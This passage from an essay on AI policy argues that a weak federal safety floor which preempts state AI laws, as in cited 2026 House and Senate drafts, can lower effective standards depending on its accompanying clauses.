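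A more concrete danger is that a weak rule replaces a stronger one. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a June 2026 House draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but would also bar states from regulating AI model development for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws, but in exchange would create a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. If a state sets a safety floor of 0.4 and a new federal law replaces it with one of 0.3, a developer that prefers 0.2 drops from 0.4 to 0.3.

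Whether a weak floor is a good first step therefore depends heavily on the clauses that accompany it. A floor that leaves stricter state laws and liability in place displaces little, and its main drawback is the time campaigners spend on it. But if it overrides those laws and liability, it has to be judged against the rules that states and courts would otherwise have applied, including any they would have adopted during the three years.
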